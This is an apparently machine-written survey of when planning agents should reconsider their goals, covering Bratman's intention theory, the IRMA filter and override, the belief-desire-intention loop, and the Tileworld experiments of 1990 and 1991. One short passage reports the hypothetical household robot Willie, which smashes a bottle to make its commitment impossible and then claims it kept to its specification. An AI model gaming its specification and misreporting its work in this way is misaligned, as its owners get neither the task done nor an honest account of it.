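# Benchmark environments for testing when agents should reconsider their goals and replan

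## Why an agent must choose when to think again

Intention reconsideration means rethinking a goal one has already adopted. Any agent whose thinking takes time, human or machine, must choose when to do this. It will get little done if it reconsiders constantly, but if it never does, it will keep pursuing goals that are no longer worthwhile. Philosophers and computer scientists took up the problem together in the late 1980s, and since 1990 researchers have studied it mainly in simulated worlds that keep changing while the agent reasons.

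Suppose a delivery robot is carrying a message to an office 20 seconds away. The delivery is worth 4 points, and the request expires in 25 seconds. A second request, worth 6 points, then arrives from an office 22 seconds away in the opposite direction and expires in 30 seconds. If the robot continues with its first delivery, it earns 4 points. If it stops for three seconds to compare the requests, it can switch and earn 6. But if the comparison takes ten seconds, both requests expire before the robot can reach either office, and it earns nothing. The robot must therefore decide whether to compare the requests before it knows what the comparison would show.

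### The cost of reasoning

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) wrote in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the assumptions behind the deliberation. Decision theorists had mostly overlooked this problem. They took a set of options as given and worked out which had the highest expected utility (the value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), as if the calculation took no time. AI planning researchers wrote programs that searched for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, and assumed that the starting conditions would not change before the plan was ready. Some of these programs could detect a failure during execution and make a new plan, but the researchers also assumed that the world would not change during replanning.

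Even a flawless reasoner can guarantee only that its choice was best when it last observed the world. Payne (2013) calls this property calculative rationality in the lecture *Practical Reasoning Agents*.

Several kinds of thinking compete for the agent's time. Deliberation is deciding which goal to pursue, as when the robot weighs one request against the other. Means-ends reasoning is working out how to achieve a chosen goal, as when the robot works out a route. Replanning is making a new plan during execution, usually for the same goal, though in some experiments for a newly chosen one. The robot replans when it finds a corridor blocked and looks for another way to the same office. An agent that replans quickly but never deliberates will keep looking for a way to an office even after nobody there wants the message.

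### Intentions as settled questions

The 1988 paper drew on the theory of intention in Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). In this theory, an intention differs from a strong desire. A desire to play basketball this afternoon competes with other desires, but once a person intends to play, the matter is settled and she normally stops weighing the pros and cons. Bratman notes in *Two Faces of Intention* that people will even pick one of several equally attractive options and then organise their later conduct around it.

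Intentions are parts of plans, and those plans are partial. Somebody who decides to read a certain book today may not yet have decided whether to borrow it or buy it. Her decision gives her a definite problem to reason about, which is how to get the book. Her existing plans rule out some options. If she plans to spend all her cash at lunch, she can't consistently plan to pay cash for the book, but she can still plan to buy it, because she could use a credit card. She can also plan the rest of her day assuming that she will have the book.

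Intentions save effort only if the agent tends not to reconsider them. A person who reconsidered the decision about the book every few minutes would gain nothing from having made it. Commitment is how strongly an agent keeps to its intentions when the world changes, and it can be too weak or too strong. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque illustrated this in 1990 with an imaginary household robot, Willie, whose story Payne retells. Willie's owner asks for a beer, and Willie agrees but then decides to do something else. After the manufacturer adjusts it, Willie brings the beer even though the owner has since cancelled the request. After more adjustment, Willie drops a commitment only when it has fulfilled it or can no longer do so. It then smashes the bottle on the way, which makes the commitment impossible to fulfil, and reports that it has kept to its specification.

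Some philosophers object that intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani replies in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that a designer of artificial agents can leave that question open. The design depends on intentions having a different function from desires, and a designer can give them that function whatever they consist of.

### The filter and the override

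Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned the theory into a design for the reasoning part of an artificial agent. The design was called IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture) by 1990. The agent stores its beliefs, desires and intentions, along with a library of recipes for action that it knows but has not adopted. A means-ends reasoner proposes ways to fill in the agent's partial plans, and an "opportunity analyzer" proposes new options when the agent perceives a change in its surroundings, welcome or not.

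Each option then goes through two tests in parallel. The compatibility filter checks whether the option fits the agent's existing plans, and the filter override checks whether it meets any of a set of conditions describing problems and opportunities that justify reconsidering an existing intention. If the option fits, the agent deliberates about it, weighing it against any rivals. If it doesn't fit, the agent ignores it unless it meets an override condition. In that case, the agent deliberates between the new option and the intention that conflicts with it, and may well keep the old intention.

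The filter has to run with little computation, since its purpose is to save it. Bratman and colleagues suggested that it might check only for clashes in time and place, which a fast algorithm can detect in many cases. They accepted that such a filter might be "leaky", letting through options that conflict with the agent's plans, or "clogged", blocking options that don't.

The override must also take little computation. Cariani argues that if such an override could predict perfectly which options would win in deliberation, the agent would have no need to deliberate, so any override worth adding to a deliberating agent will make mistakes. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), who tested a version of the architecture in a simulated grid, acknowledged in *Introducing the Tileworld* that a separate filter may be redundant where deliberation is very simple.

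### Thinking in vain, and failing to think

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the possible mistakes with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a faulty video display. She assumes the picture tube has burnt out, plans to replace it and takes a new tube along. Their six scenarios differ in what she finds on arrival and whether she reconsiders her plan.

| What Rosie finds | Reconsiders? | What follows | Did the choice pay? |
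|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Yes | She turns it up, which is far cheaper than a new tube | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes | She repairs it, but the gain is smaller than the cost of the time spent deciding | No |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | She replaces it as planned, so the deliberation changed nothing | No |
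| A spare tube of another kind, worse than hers | No | She uses her own, as she would have done after deliberating | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare with hers | No | She misses an improvement that was worth the thought | No |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing would displace important work | No | She uses the inferior tube and gets on with her other tasks | Yes |

In the paper's terms, Rosie is cautious when she reconsiders and bold when she doesn't. The paper uses these words for single occasions, but later experimenters applied them to whole agents, calling an agent bold if it finishes its current plan before reconsidering and cautious if it reconsiders at every opportunity. The table also separates whether Rosie chooses the better option from whether she was right to think about the choice. She can switch to a better option and still end up worse off for having reconsidered,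 and she can be right to knowingly leave a better option unexamined.

No setting of the override prevents both wasted reconsideration and missed opportunities. If tubes are very expensive, Rosie does well to reconsider whenever a cheaper remedy turns up, though she will sometimes waste time on an old tube that she ends up replacing anyway. If she is less ready to reconsider, she will waste less time but miss some savings. If the tubes are much alike, she does well to ignore spares, even though she will occasionally miss a better one. The best setting depends on how often each situation arises and how much is at stake, which can't be determined from Rosie's design because both depend on her surroundings.

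Bratman's standard for people is similar. He holds that people usually keep or reopen their intentions out of habit, without deliberating, and that doing so is rational if the habit is reasonable to have, judged broadly by its consequences. He restricts this standard for reflective human beings, but in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* he conjectures that an unrestricted version may suit the AI project of designing a resource-bounded planner. A designer who accepts this conjecture will judge an override by its results over many cases.

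### The belief-desire-intention loop

Textbooks present agents of this kind through a simple program, the belief-desire-intention control loop. Payne builds it up in seven versions. The last can be written as follows, where B stands for the agent's beliefs, D for the options it is considering (its desires), I for its intentions and π for its plan:

```
set B and I to their initial values
repeat forever:
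    observe the world and update B
    D := options(B, I)               deliberation: list the options
    I := choose(B, D, I)             deliberation: commit to some of them
    π := plan(B, I)                  means-ends reasoning
    until π is empty, or I is achieved, or I is impossible:
        carry out the next action in π and remove it from π
        observe the world and update B
        if reconsider(I, B):         <== THINK AGAIN?
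            D := options(B, I)
            I := choose(B, D, I)
        if π no longer suits I, given B:
            π := plan(B, I)          replanning
```

The earlier versions correspond to different degrees of commitment. Without the reconsideration step and the tests for success and impossibility, the agent is blindly committed to its goal. It replans when the plan fails but doesn't question the goal until the plan has run out. With the two tests restored, it is single-minded and gives up a goal once it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. An open-minded agent deliberates again after every action, which takes a lot of computation. The marked line lets a designer choose any degree of commitment from bold, where `reconsider` always returns "no", to cautious, where it always returns "yes".

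Unlike the 1988 architecture, the loop has no override. Cariani notes that Michael Wooldridge's textbook account of such agents also leaves it out. In the 1988 design, a particular new option triggers the override, whereas the agent in the loop decides whether to reconsider before it has generated any new options, using only its beliefs and intentions. Payne uses the name `filter` for the function written here as `choose`, but that function performs deliberation and has little to do with the compatibility filter.

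Payne's test of a good `reconsider` function is also coarser than Bratman and colleagues'. The function is correct if the agent deliberates and changes its intentions, or if it doesn't deliberate and wouldn't have changed them anyway. By that test, Rosie was right to spend a long time finding a slightly better repair, and wrong not to consider a slightly better tube when she had important work waiting. Bratman and colleagues reached the opposite judgment in both cases because they took into account the time and effort of deliberating.

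### Why the question needed experiments

Other researchers doubted that an agent should reason like this at run time. In the late 1980s Philip Agre and David Chapman, Rodney Brooks, and Leslie Kaelbling worked on agents whose designers decide in advance what to do in each kind of situation, so that the running agent only has to recognise the situation and react. Agre and Chapman's program Pengi played a video game, Pengo, in this way. Others, including Eric Horvitz, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, kept explicit reasoning and tried to control it by having the agent estimate whether further thought was worth the time, an approach called metareasoning. The filter and override also control explicit reasoning, but they use a quick rule instead of an estimate.

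Both positions rested on quantities that nobody had measured. Reactions prepared in advance take almost no time to use, but Pollack and Ringuette called it an open question whether preparing them was feasible in complex domains. Controlled reasoning can deal with cases the designer didn't foresee, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how fast the world changes and how long the reasoning takes. Chapman attributed Pengi's success to the game, in which objects move slowly compared with the program's cycle, few of them matter at any moment, and those few are easy to find. He gave this explanation at a 1990 workshop at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose papers Drummond, Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1991) edited as *Collected Notes from The Benchmarks and Metrics Workshop*. Paul Rosenbloom pointed out there that most architectures can be made to do almost anything if the user is ingenious enough.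 An argument about what a design can do in principle will therefore seldom rule it out.

The workshop's participants wanted experiments but disagreed on what kind. A benchmark is a fixed task for comparing systems. According to *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, the standard benchmark in planning for years was Sussman's anomaly, a puzzle with three blocks. Block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner that completes either half of the goal first has to undo it to complete the other. Nothing moves while the planner thinks, so the puzzle can't test when a planner should stop thinking.

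A testbed is an adjustable environment for controlled experiments. The experimenter changes one feature, such as the rate at which the world changes, holds the others fixed and observes how performance responds. Pat Langley argued at the workshop that this often requires artificial domains, because the causes of a difference in performance are hard to separate in real problems. Paul Cohen and Adele Howe complained that benchmarks encourage researchers to build systems that score well and to treat any unexpected behaviour as a bug. They wanted researchers to form hypotheses about why a system behaves as it does, and to measure the supposed causes as well as the results. Cohen's laboratory had built a testbed called Phoenix, in which simulated bulldozers fight forest fires in Yellowstone National Park while the wind shifts, and had already run more than two thousand episodes in it.

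Chapman warned that random variation in simulated worlds is usually uniform, whereas variation in the real world has patterns an agent can exploit, so a simplified world may be hard in an unrealistic way. Brooks's slides described simulations as "doomed to succeed". Pollack, who found Phoenix complex and too closely tied to firefighting, presented the Tileworld, a grid with adjustable settings that she and Marc Ringuette had designed. She called it a tunable benchmark, though the terms were not yet settled and she meant it to serve as a testbed. She wanted to learn which design choices work best given the features of an environment and its tasks, and some facts about the agent, such as how fast it thinks relative to how fast it acts.

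## The Tileworld of 1990 and its first experiments

Pollack and Ringuette gave the simulated robot in their Tileworld a version of the filter and override from the 1988 architecture and ran it in worlds of different speeds. They expected the best way to control the robot's reasoning to depend largely on its world. The filter lowered the robot's score in slow worlds and brought no net benefit in fast ones.

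### The grid and its rules

The agent occupies one cell of a grid like a chessboard and moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. The grid also contains tiles, obstacles and holes. The agent can push tiles, which take up one cell each, but not obstacles. A hole covers one or more cells, and when the agent pushes a tile onto one of them, the tile and that part of the hole disappear and leave ordinary floor. Each hole has a limited lifetime and its own score, which the agent knows in advance and earns only by filling every cell of the hole. Tiles, obstacles and holes appear and disappear throughout the game, whatever the agent is doing.

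To push a tile to the left, the agent must first get to the right of it, and a tile against a wall can only slide along the wall. Working out how to fill a hole is a small route-finding problem (means-ends reasoning), while deciding which hole to fill is a separate question (deliberation). An agent that leaves a three-cell hole after filling two of its cells has earned nothing so far, but those cells stay filled, so it can come back and finish with one more tile if the hole is still there.

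The workshop notes edited by Drummond and colleagues include a starting grid from Pollack's slides, with two holes of three cells each and about thirty tiles. According to her slides, the grid represents an office in which a robot makes deliveries. The appearance of a hole corresponds to a delivery request, the hole to the destination, the tiles to messages or objects, and the open cells to hallways. Pollack thought the game could also represent planning logistics, handling malfunctions and scheduling loads.

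The agent's only goal is to score as many points as possible, and its score is the only measure of its performance. This makes it easy to compare two agents in the same world, but hard to compare results from different worlds. A score of 2,000 is good if the holes that appeared were worth 2,500 points in all, and poor if they were worth 10,000.

### What the experimenter can adjust

Pollack and Ringuette called the adjustable settings "knobs". The main ones are below, with their meaning in the delivery office.

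| Setting | What it changes in the grid | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamism | How often new holes appear | How fast requests come in |
| Hostility | How often obstacles appear | How often something blocks a corridor |
| Variability of value | How much holes differ in score | How much more some deliveries matter than others |
| Variability of difficulty | How much holes differ in size and in distance from tiles | How much longer some errands take than others |
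| Hard or soft deadlines | Whether a hole vanishes suddenly or loses value gradually | Whether a late delivery is worthless or just worth less |
| Relative speed of acting and thinking | How much the agent can reason in the time it takes to move | How fast the robot's computer is compared with its wheels |

The last setting is the agent's thinking speed, which has a different effect from dynamism. An agent that only thinks more slowly can still reach as many holes as before, but it chooses among them using older information. When holes come and go twice as fast, the agent has less time both to think and to move.

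Pollack later explained in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* that each setting in the original Tileworld represented a feature of real environments that the designers thought was important. They kept everything else as simple as they could, to give the experimenter as much control as possible and keep the results from depending on the details of one application.

The simulator can also run different agents through the same series of pseudo-random worlds, so one agent can't outscore another just because it happened to get better holes.

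Pollack wanted the agent to be adjustable for a similar reason. If two laboratories each wrote an agent and one scored higher, the cause might be better programming rather than better design. With a single adjustable agent, the experimenter can change one part of the reasoning and keep the rest of the program the same. Her slides list three things to adjust: the ratio of acting to thinking, the method of deliberation, and the "threshold function" that determines when the agent stops to deliberate.

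### How the agent decides what to consider

The Tileworld agent has an acting cycle, which carries out the moves in its current plan, and a reasoning cycle, which works out what to do next. The two run in parallel, so the agent can keep pushing a tile towards one hole while it considers whether another would be better. Unlike a robot that has to stand still to think, it loses time by deliberating only if the moves it makes meanwhile go towards a hole that it then abandons, or if it runs out of planned moves before it has decided what to do.

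A new hole gives the agent a new option, but the agent works on one hole at a time, so filling the new hole now would conflict with its intention to fill the current one. The compatibility filter therefore blocks the option unless the override applies. Under the override, the agent deliberates about the new hole only if its score exceeds that of the current hole by at least a threshold number of points. A high threshold makes the agent bold, and a low one makes it cautious. The threshold can even be negative, in which case the agent also considers holes worth less than the one it is filling.

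Bratman and colleagues had suggested in a footnote that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, raising the threshold when it noticed too much fruitless deliberation and lowering it when it noticed too many missed opportunities. In the 1990 experiments, the experimenter set the threshold, and Pollack's slides listed having the agent adjust it as future work.

An option that passes the threshold goes to deliberation, for which Pollack and Ringuette wrote two methods. The simpler one chooses the hole with the highest score. With any threshold above zero, this method adds nothing, because a new hole reaches deliberation only if it is worth more than the current one, so the agent always switches.

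The second method takes account of the work involved. It calculates a "likely value" for each hole:

```
                                 score of the hole
likely value = -----------------------------------------------------------
               distance from agent to hole
                 + 2 × (sum of distances from hole to each tile needed)
```

The denominator is a rough estimate of the number of steps needed to fill the hole, so the likely value is an estimate of points per step. The agent walks to the hole, then goes out to each tile and pushes it back, so the distance between the hole and each tile counts twice. The calculation uses the tiles nearest the hole, one for each cell left to fill. If the grid has too few tiles, the likely value is zero.

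### A worked example

Suppose the agent is working on hole A, which is worth 60 points. The hole is 4 steps away and needs two tiles, which lie 2 and 3 steps from it. Filling it should take 4 + 2 × (2 + 3) = 14 steps, so its likely value is 60/14, or about 4.3.

Hole B then appears. It is worth 90 points, but it is 10 steps away and needs a tile that lies 10 steps from it. Filling it should take 10 + 2 × 10 = 30 steps, which gives a likely value of 90/30, or 3.

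B is worth 30 points more than A. With a threshold of 20, the agent therefore deliberates about B, compares 3 with 4.3, and keeps A. With a threshold of 50, the agent also keeps A, but without deliberating about B. So far the higher threshold looks better.

A new hole, C, is worth 70 points. It is 2 steps away and needs one tile, which is 1 step from the hole. Its likely value is 70/4, or 17.5, about four times that of A.

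| Threshold | Hole B (30 points more than A) | Hole C (10 points more than A) | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Considered | Considered | Switches to C |
| 20 | Considered | Ignored | Keeps A |
| 50 | Ignored | Ignored | Keeps A |

With a threshold of 20, the agent considers the hole that isn't worth pursuing and ignores the one that is. The threshold compares only scores, but a hole's likely value also depends on its distance, so the threshold can be a poor guide to which holes are worth considering. If C disappears before the agent has finished with A, the filter has made the agent miss 70 points and saved only one small calculation.

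With a threshold of 0 or 20, the simpler deliberation method would make a different mistake by choosing B, which has the highest score of the three but the lowest rate of return.

The likely value also has faults. It overestimates the work when a tile lies on the agent's way to the hole, since the agent can push the tile along as it goes. It values each hole separately, so it doesn't reflect how easy it is to fill two nearby holes one after the other. It also leaves out the time a hole has left. If A were due to vanish in 10 steps, the agent could not fill it in time, because filling it takes 14 steps, but the formula would still give A a value of 4.3.

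### The human player

Pollack and Ringuette started from a baseline world that changed at a moderate pace. A competent agent could do reasonably well in it but would lose points by wasting time or choosing badly. They ran 30 trials for each condition, each lasting 5,000 ticks of the simulated clock. In Pollack's later version of the Tileworld, a tick is the time the agent takes to move one cell. If the same was true in 1990, an agent had time to fill about 350 holes as easy as A in each trial, provided that many appeared.

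A human also played the game in the first experiment and got the highest score at normal speed, but fell behind at high speed.

The result at normal speed shows that the program could have scored more points. A person who could see the whole grid could find better choices and had time to act on them. At high speed, those choices came too late. The ranking of the players therefore depended on the speed of the world, the kind of dependence Pollack and Ringuette had predicted. But a person differs from the program in many ways, so the comparison can't show which part of the program's reasoning to change.

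### The threshold experiment

In the second experiment, Pollack and Ringuette tested the filter by varying its threshold from −100 to 100 and repeating the trials at different speeds. At −100, the agent would deliberate about a new hole even if it was worth 100 points less than the current one, so the filter blocked practically nothing. At 100, a new hole had to be worth 100 points more, so the agent in effect ignored all new holes until it had finished with the current one.

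According to the theory behind the filter, a high threshold should do badly in slow worlds, where the agent has plenty of time to think, and well in fast ones, where it doesn't. As predicted, filtering out new holes lowered the score in slow worlds. The filter did less harm as the pace increased, but it brought no net benefit even in the fast worlds.

These results only partly support the idea that the best strategy depends on the environment. How much filtering hurt performance depended on the speed of the world, but the best threshold hardly changed, because an agent that considered every new hole did at least as well as the others at every speed. A designer who knew nothing about the agent's environment could therefore have left the filter out without hurting performance.

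### A bias towards the current goal

In the third experiment, Pollack and Ringuette tried another way of making the agent stick to its goals. They added a bias towards existing intentions to the deliberation itself, so that a new hole had to beat the current one by a margin. Unlike a high threshold, which stops the agent from evaluating most new holes, the bias applies only once the agent has evaluated them, so it saves no deliberation. It can save means-ends reasoning, because the agent has already worked out how to fill the current hole and would have to start again for another.

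The likely-value formula gives a second reason for such a bias. Suppose the agent has set out to fill A and has just reached the first tile, 2 steps from the hole. The formula now gives A a value of 60/(2 + 4 + 6), or 5, because it still counts a full round trip for that tile, although the agent has already made the outward half. The agent needs 2 steps to push the tile to the hole and 6 more to fetch the other one, so the true value is 60/8, or 7.5. If a new hole with a likely value of 6 appeared at that moment, an unbiased agent would drop A by mistake. Multiplying the value of the current hole by 1.5 would prevent this.

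The mistake is largest when the agent has just reached a distant tile, and it disappears once the tile is in the hole. After filling the first cell of A, the agent is at the hole and needs one more tile from 3 steps away, so the formula gives 60/6 = 10, which is about right. A fixed bias would then be too strong, and the agent would turn down a new hole with a likely value of 12 that it should take.

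### Why the filter did not help

Pollack and Ringuette offered several explanations. The first was that their agent's deliberation took too little computation for the filter to save much. The agent calculated one fraction for each hole and picked the largest, while checking the threshold took a subtraction and a comparison. Running the two cycles in parallel further reduced the time lost to deliberation, since the agent could keep moving while it deliberated.

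Another explanation was that the world offered too many opportunities. When good new holes keep appearing, an agent that ignores them is likely to miss a better hole than the one it is pursuing.

A simple calculation combines these two explanations. Suppose the agent could earn c points in the time it takes to consider a new hole, that considering the hole leads to a switch with probability p, and that a switch gains g points on average. Ignoring the hole saves c points but gives up an average of p × g, so the filter helps only if c is larger than p × g. If one new hole in ten is worth switching to and the average gain is 20 points, p × g is 2 points. An agent that earns 4 points per step earns 2 points in half a step, so the filter helps only if considering a hole takes more than half as long as moving one cell. Quick deliberation makes c small and plentiful opportunities make p × g large,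 so both make the filter less likely to help.

The arithmetic also shows why a faster world does not necessarily favour the filter. As the pace increases, the agent loses more with each moment it spends thinking. But it can also fill fewer of the holes that appear, so choosing good ones matters more.

The last explanation was that the measurements were noisy. Pollack and Ringuette used processor time to determine how long the agent's reasoning took, and this varied between trials. The same agent in the same world could finish reasoning slightly earlier in one trial than in another, and then make different moves from that point on. Averaging over 30 trials reduces random variation to about 18 per cent of its single-trial level (one divided by the square root of 30), but the remaining variation could still hide a small benefit.

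Noise might therefore have hidden a modest advantage of filtering in the fast worlds, but it is a poor explanation for the results in the slow ones, where filtering visibly hurt performance. That loss would be expected if deliberation took little time and good holes were common.

Pollack later blamed mainly the design of the game. The original agent had only one kind of goal, filling a hole, and it got the same score however it did so. This left "very little about which to deliberate" and made it hard to study the value of extra deliberation. The planning researcher Steve Hanks, quoted by Paul Cohen (1995) in *Ecological Validity*, also points out that the agent's information about the world was complete, perfect and free.

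The 1990 results therefore provide little evidence about agents that deliberate slowly, the kind the filter was designed for. A proper test would have to make deliberation take longer and measure that time in a way that didn't depend on the computer running the simulation. Commitment to existing goals did prove useful in later experiments, the first of which used a simplified version of the same grid.

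## Bold and cautious agents: the experiments of 1991

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) reported the first experiments to show a benefit from commitment. The experiments made planning slow and measured its duration on a simulated clock. They compared agents that finished each plan before making another with agents that replanned along the way. When planning took a long time, the agents that finished their plans scored higher, and they scored higher still if they also gave up on a hole as soon as it vanished.

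### A grid without tiles

Kinny and Georgeff removed the tiles from the Tileworld, so the agent earns a hole's score by moving onto it. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, use the same version of the grid and list two more simplifications. The agent knows the state of the whole grid perfectly without using any resources, and each of its plans is a correct and complete route to a single hole.

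These changes make filling each hole quicker and more uniform. A hole 4 steps away now takes 4 steps to fill, whereas in the 1990 game it could take 14 because the agent had to fetch two tiles. The agent also loses less by switching to another hole, because it never leaves one half-filled. It loses only the steps it has walked, and not even those if the new hole lies in the same direction.

Each time the agent replans in these experiments, it considers all the holes on the grid, chooses its target afresh and works out how to get there. It deliberates and does its means-ends reasoning in one operation and can't do either alone, so Kinny and Georgeff measured the combined value of keeping to a goal and keeping to a route.

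The 1991 experiments also defined commitment differently. The 1990 agent compared the score of each new hole with a threshold. The 1991 agent's degree of commitment is instead the number of steps it takes before it replans. A bold agent walks the whole route first, a cautious agent replans after every step, and other agents fall in between. Pollack later called this a modified notion of filtering and considered the original better motivated.

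### Measuring time and success

In 1990, the speed of the processor had determined how long the agent's reasoning took. Kinny and Georgeff instead set a fixed amount of simulated time for each plan. If a tick is the time the agent takes to move one cell, a planning time of 4 means the agent could have moved four cells while making the plan. The world advances by 4 ticks even if the program finds the route in a thousandth of a second.

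The agent stands still while it plans, whereas the 1990 agent could keep pushing a tile. Reconsidering therefore loses the agent a definite number of points, which the experimenter controls. An agent that would otherwise earn 4 points per step loses 16 points each time it plans for 4 ticks. In the earlier calculation for the 1990 game, considering a new hole gained an average of 2 points, so an agent that loses 16 points by planning would do much better to ignore new holes.

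The rate of world change is the number of steps the world takes for each step of the agent. If a hole lasts 300 world steps, the agent has time for 300 moves at a rate of 1 but only 30 at a rate of 10. At the higher rate, new holes also appear ten times as often per agent step. Planning time is a separate setting, so the experimenter can make planning slower without changing how many moves the agent could make before a hole vanishes.

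Kinny and Georgeff measured success as effectiveness, which is the agent's score divided by the total score of all the holes that appeared:

```
                       points the agent earned
effectiveness = --------------------------------------
                 points available from all the holes
```

Dividing scores by the available points makes it possible to plot results from slow and fast worlds on one graph. A low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the agent chose badly, because no agent could reach every hole in a fast world. Simari and Parsons point out that such experiments compare strategies with one another but don't measure how far the best one falls short of the optimum.

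In the standard experiment, each point on the graph was an agent's average over five games. This leaves random variation at about 45 per cent of its single-game level, compared with 18 per cent for the 30 trials of 1990, though the simulated clock removed the variation from the computer's timing. Five games are enough to reveal a large difference between two agents, but a small gap between two curves could be due to chance.

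### The arithmetic of commitment

Suppose a hole is 10 steps away and nothing happens that would make the agent choose another. The time it takes to arrive is the walking time plus the planning time for every plan it makes on the way:

```
arrival time = steps to the hole + planning time × number of plans
```

A bold agent makes one plan, and a cautious agent makes ten. An agent that replans every four steps makes three, at the start and after its fourth and eighth steps.

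| Agent | Plans made | Arrival with planning time 4 | Arrival with planning time 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1 | 14 ticks | 10.5 ticks |
| Replans every 4 steps | 3 | 22 ticks | 11.5 ticks |
| Cautious | 10 | 50 ticks | 15 ticks |

If the hole lasts 30 ticks after the agent starts planning, all three agents reach it when the planning time is 0.5. When the planning time is 4, the bold agent arrives with 16 ticks to spare, and the agent that replans every four steps arrives with 8. The cautious agent has taken only six steps when the hole disappears. All its plans were correct, and each kept it on the same route.

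The delay also limits how many holes an agent can reach. With a planning time of 4 and holes that last 30 ticks, the bold agent can reach a hole up to 26 steps away, but the cautious agent only 6. The number of cells within a given distance grows roughly with the square of the distance, so on an open grid the bold agent can reach about 17 times as many cells. With a planning time of 0.5, the limits are 29 and 20 steps, and the bold agent can reach only about twice as many cells.

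The bold agent is faster, but it wastes time when the hole vanishes early. The table shows how long each agent keeps pursuing the hole after it vanishes at tick 7, assuming that each plan uses the grid as it stood when the agent began planning.

| Agent | Ticks wasted with planning time 4 | Ticks wasted with planning time 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 7 | 3.5 |
| Replans every 4 steps | 1 | 2 |
| Cautious | 3 | 0.5 |

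With the longer planning time, the cautious agent wastes more time than the agent that replans every four steps, because it starts a new plan at tick 5, while the hole is still there, and does not look at the grid again until tick 10. This result depends on when the hole vanishes. On average, the cautious agent notices the change slightly sooner than the other agent. The difference is small because the cautious agent spends four-fifths of its time planning and looks at the grid once every 5 ticks, compared with once every 8 for the other agent.

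Whether regular replanning is worthwhile depends on how these losses compare with the delay it causes. If the hole vanishes at a random point during the bold agent's ten-step walk, the agent wastes 5 ticks on average. With a planning time of 4, replanning every four steps adds 8 ticks to every successful trip, which is more than that average loss. With a planning time of 0.5, it adds only 1 tick and saves about 3 when a hole vanishes, so it is worthwhile if holes vanish on more than roughly a quarter of trips.

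This calculation leaves out the other benefit of replanning, the chance of finding a better target. A bold agent with eight steps still to go will walk past a new hole that opens beside it, while an agent that replans after every step can go to it instead.

### What the games showed

Longer planning times made the agents less effective by delaying their arrival at holes. Even a bold agent, which plans only once per hole, takes a third longer to reach a hole 10 steps away when its planning time rises from 0.5 to 4. This delay may not matter in a slow world, but in a faster one some holes will disappear before the agent reaches them.

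When planning took a long time, the bold agent did better than the agents that replanned more often. In the 1990 experiments, commitment through the filter had brought no net benefit. The rules of the two games differ in several ways, so the results may differ for more than one reason. Pollack and Ringuette suggested that the filter failed because deliberation was too quick. If so, commitment should help an agent that deliberates slowly, as it did in 1991.

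The gap between bold and cautious agents narrowed as planning took less time. In the example, a cautious agent takes more than three and a half times as long as a bold one to reach the hole when the planning time is 4, but less than one and a half times as long when it is 0.5. If planning took no time, both would arrive after 10 ticks, and the cautious agent would get the latest information without losing any time.

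At high rates of change, the cautious agent overtook the bold one. This is partly because holes vanish more often before the agent reaches them, so the bold agent wastes more of its trips. New holes also appear more often, and the bold agent ignores them until it finishes its plan.

An extremely fast world leaves less room for such a lead because the agents have little chance to behave differently. When a hole is one step away, a bold agent and a cautious agent both plan once and move once. If holes last only 3 ticks and the planning time is 0.5, neither agent can reach a hole more than two steps away. The two agents then score about the same because both miss nearly every hole.

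The results were clearer evidence than those of 1990 that the right degree of commitment depends on the agent and its surroundings. Whether boldness helped depended on how fast the world changed and how long the agent needed to plan. Pollack later found, in a richer version of the Tileworld, that the advantage of commitment rose and then fell as the world changed faster, but never became a disadvantage.

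### Watching the target

All the agents described so far replan after a set number of steps and ignore whatever happens on the grid until then, which makes their commitment blind. (Payne's blindly committed agent is less extreme, since it replans when its plan fails.) Kinny and Georgeff also tested reactive agents, which replan when a particular kind of event occurs. They tried three such events: the target disappears, any new hole appears, or a hole appears that is nearer than the target.

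A bold agent that replanned when its target disappeared beat the more cautious agents at every rate of change tested. This rule removes the main drawback of boldness without adding planning time to successful trips. With a planning time of 4, the agent in the example still takes 14 ticks to reach a hole that doesn't vanish. If the hole vanishes at tick 7, the agent starts planning for another at once instead of walking for 7 more ticks.

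Replanning in these circumstances is never wasted, because the agent needs a new target anyway. When a cautious agent replans on a schedule, it usually finds that its target is still there and still the best choice. It learns something useful that the target-watching agent doesn't already know only when a better hole has appeared. The results suggest that finding better holes was not frequent or valuable enough to justify the time spent looking for them.

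In terms of the belief-desire-intention loop, the target-watching agent is roughly single-minded. Unlike Willie, the household robot, it can't escape a commitment by making it impossible to fulfil, because it can only make a hole disappear by reaching it. It also gains nothing when a hole vanishes on its own.

Replanning whenever any hole appeared often produced worse results than ignoring all change. Suppose a new hole appears every 7 ticks, none of them is better than the current target, and planning takes 4 ticks. The agent takes only three steps before it has to stop and plan again, so it reaches a hole 10 steps away at tick 26, whereas a blind bold agent arrives at tick 14. In a faster world, where a new hole appears every 5 ticks, the agent takes one step between plans and is as slow as a cautious agent.

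Such an agent knows the grid well but has little time to act. It also reacts to many events that shouldn't affect its choice. Suppose the grid has 400 cells, the agent moves only up, down, left or right, and its target is 5 steps away. If the agent is well away from the walls, only 40 cells are nearer than the target, so a hole that appears at random has about a 10 per cent chance of being nearer. When the target is 2 steps away, the chance is 1 per cent. The interruptions therefore become less useful as the agent approaches its target, though they are just as frequent.

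An agent that replans only for a nearer hole avoids most of these interruptions. This rule works much like the override in the 1988 architecture, but it compares only the holes' distances, whereas the 1990 threshold compared only their scores. An agent using the distance rule can therefore miss a distant hole with a very high score, or stop to replan for a nearby one that is worth little.

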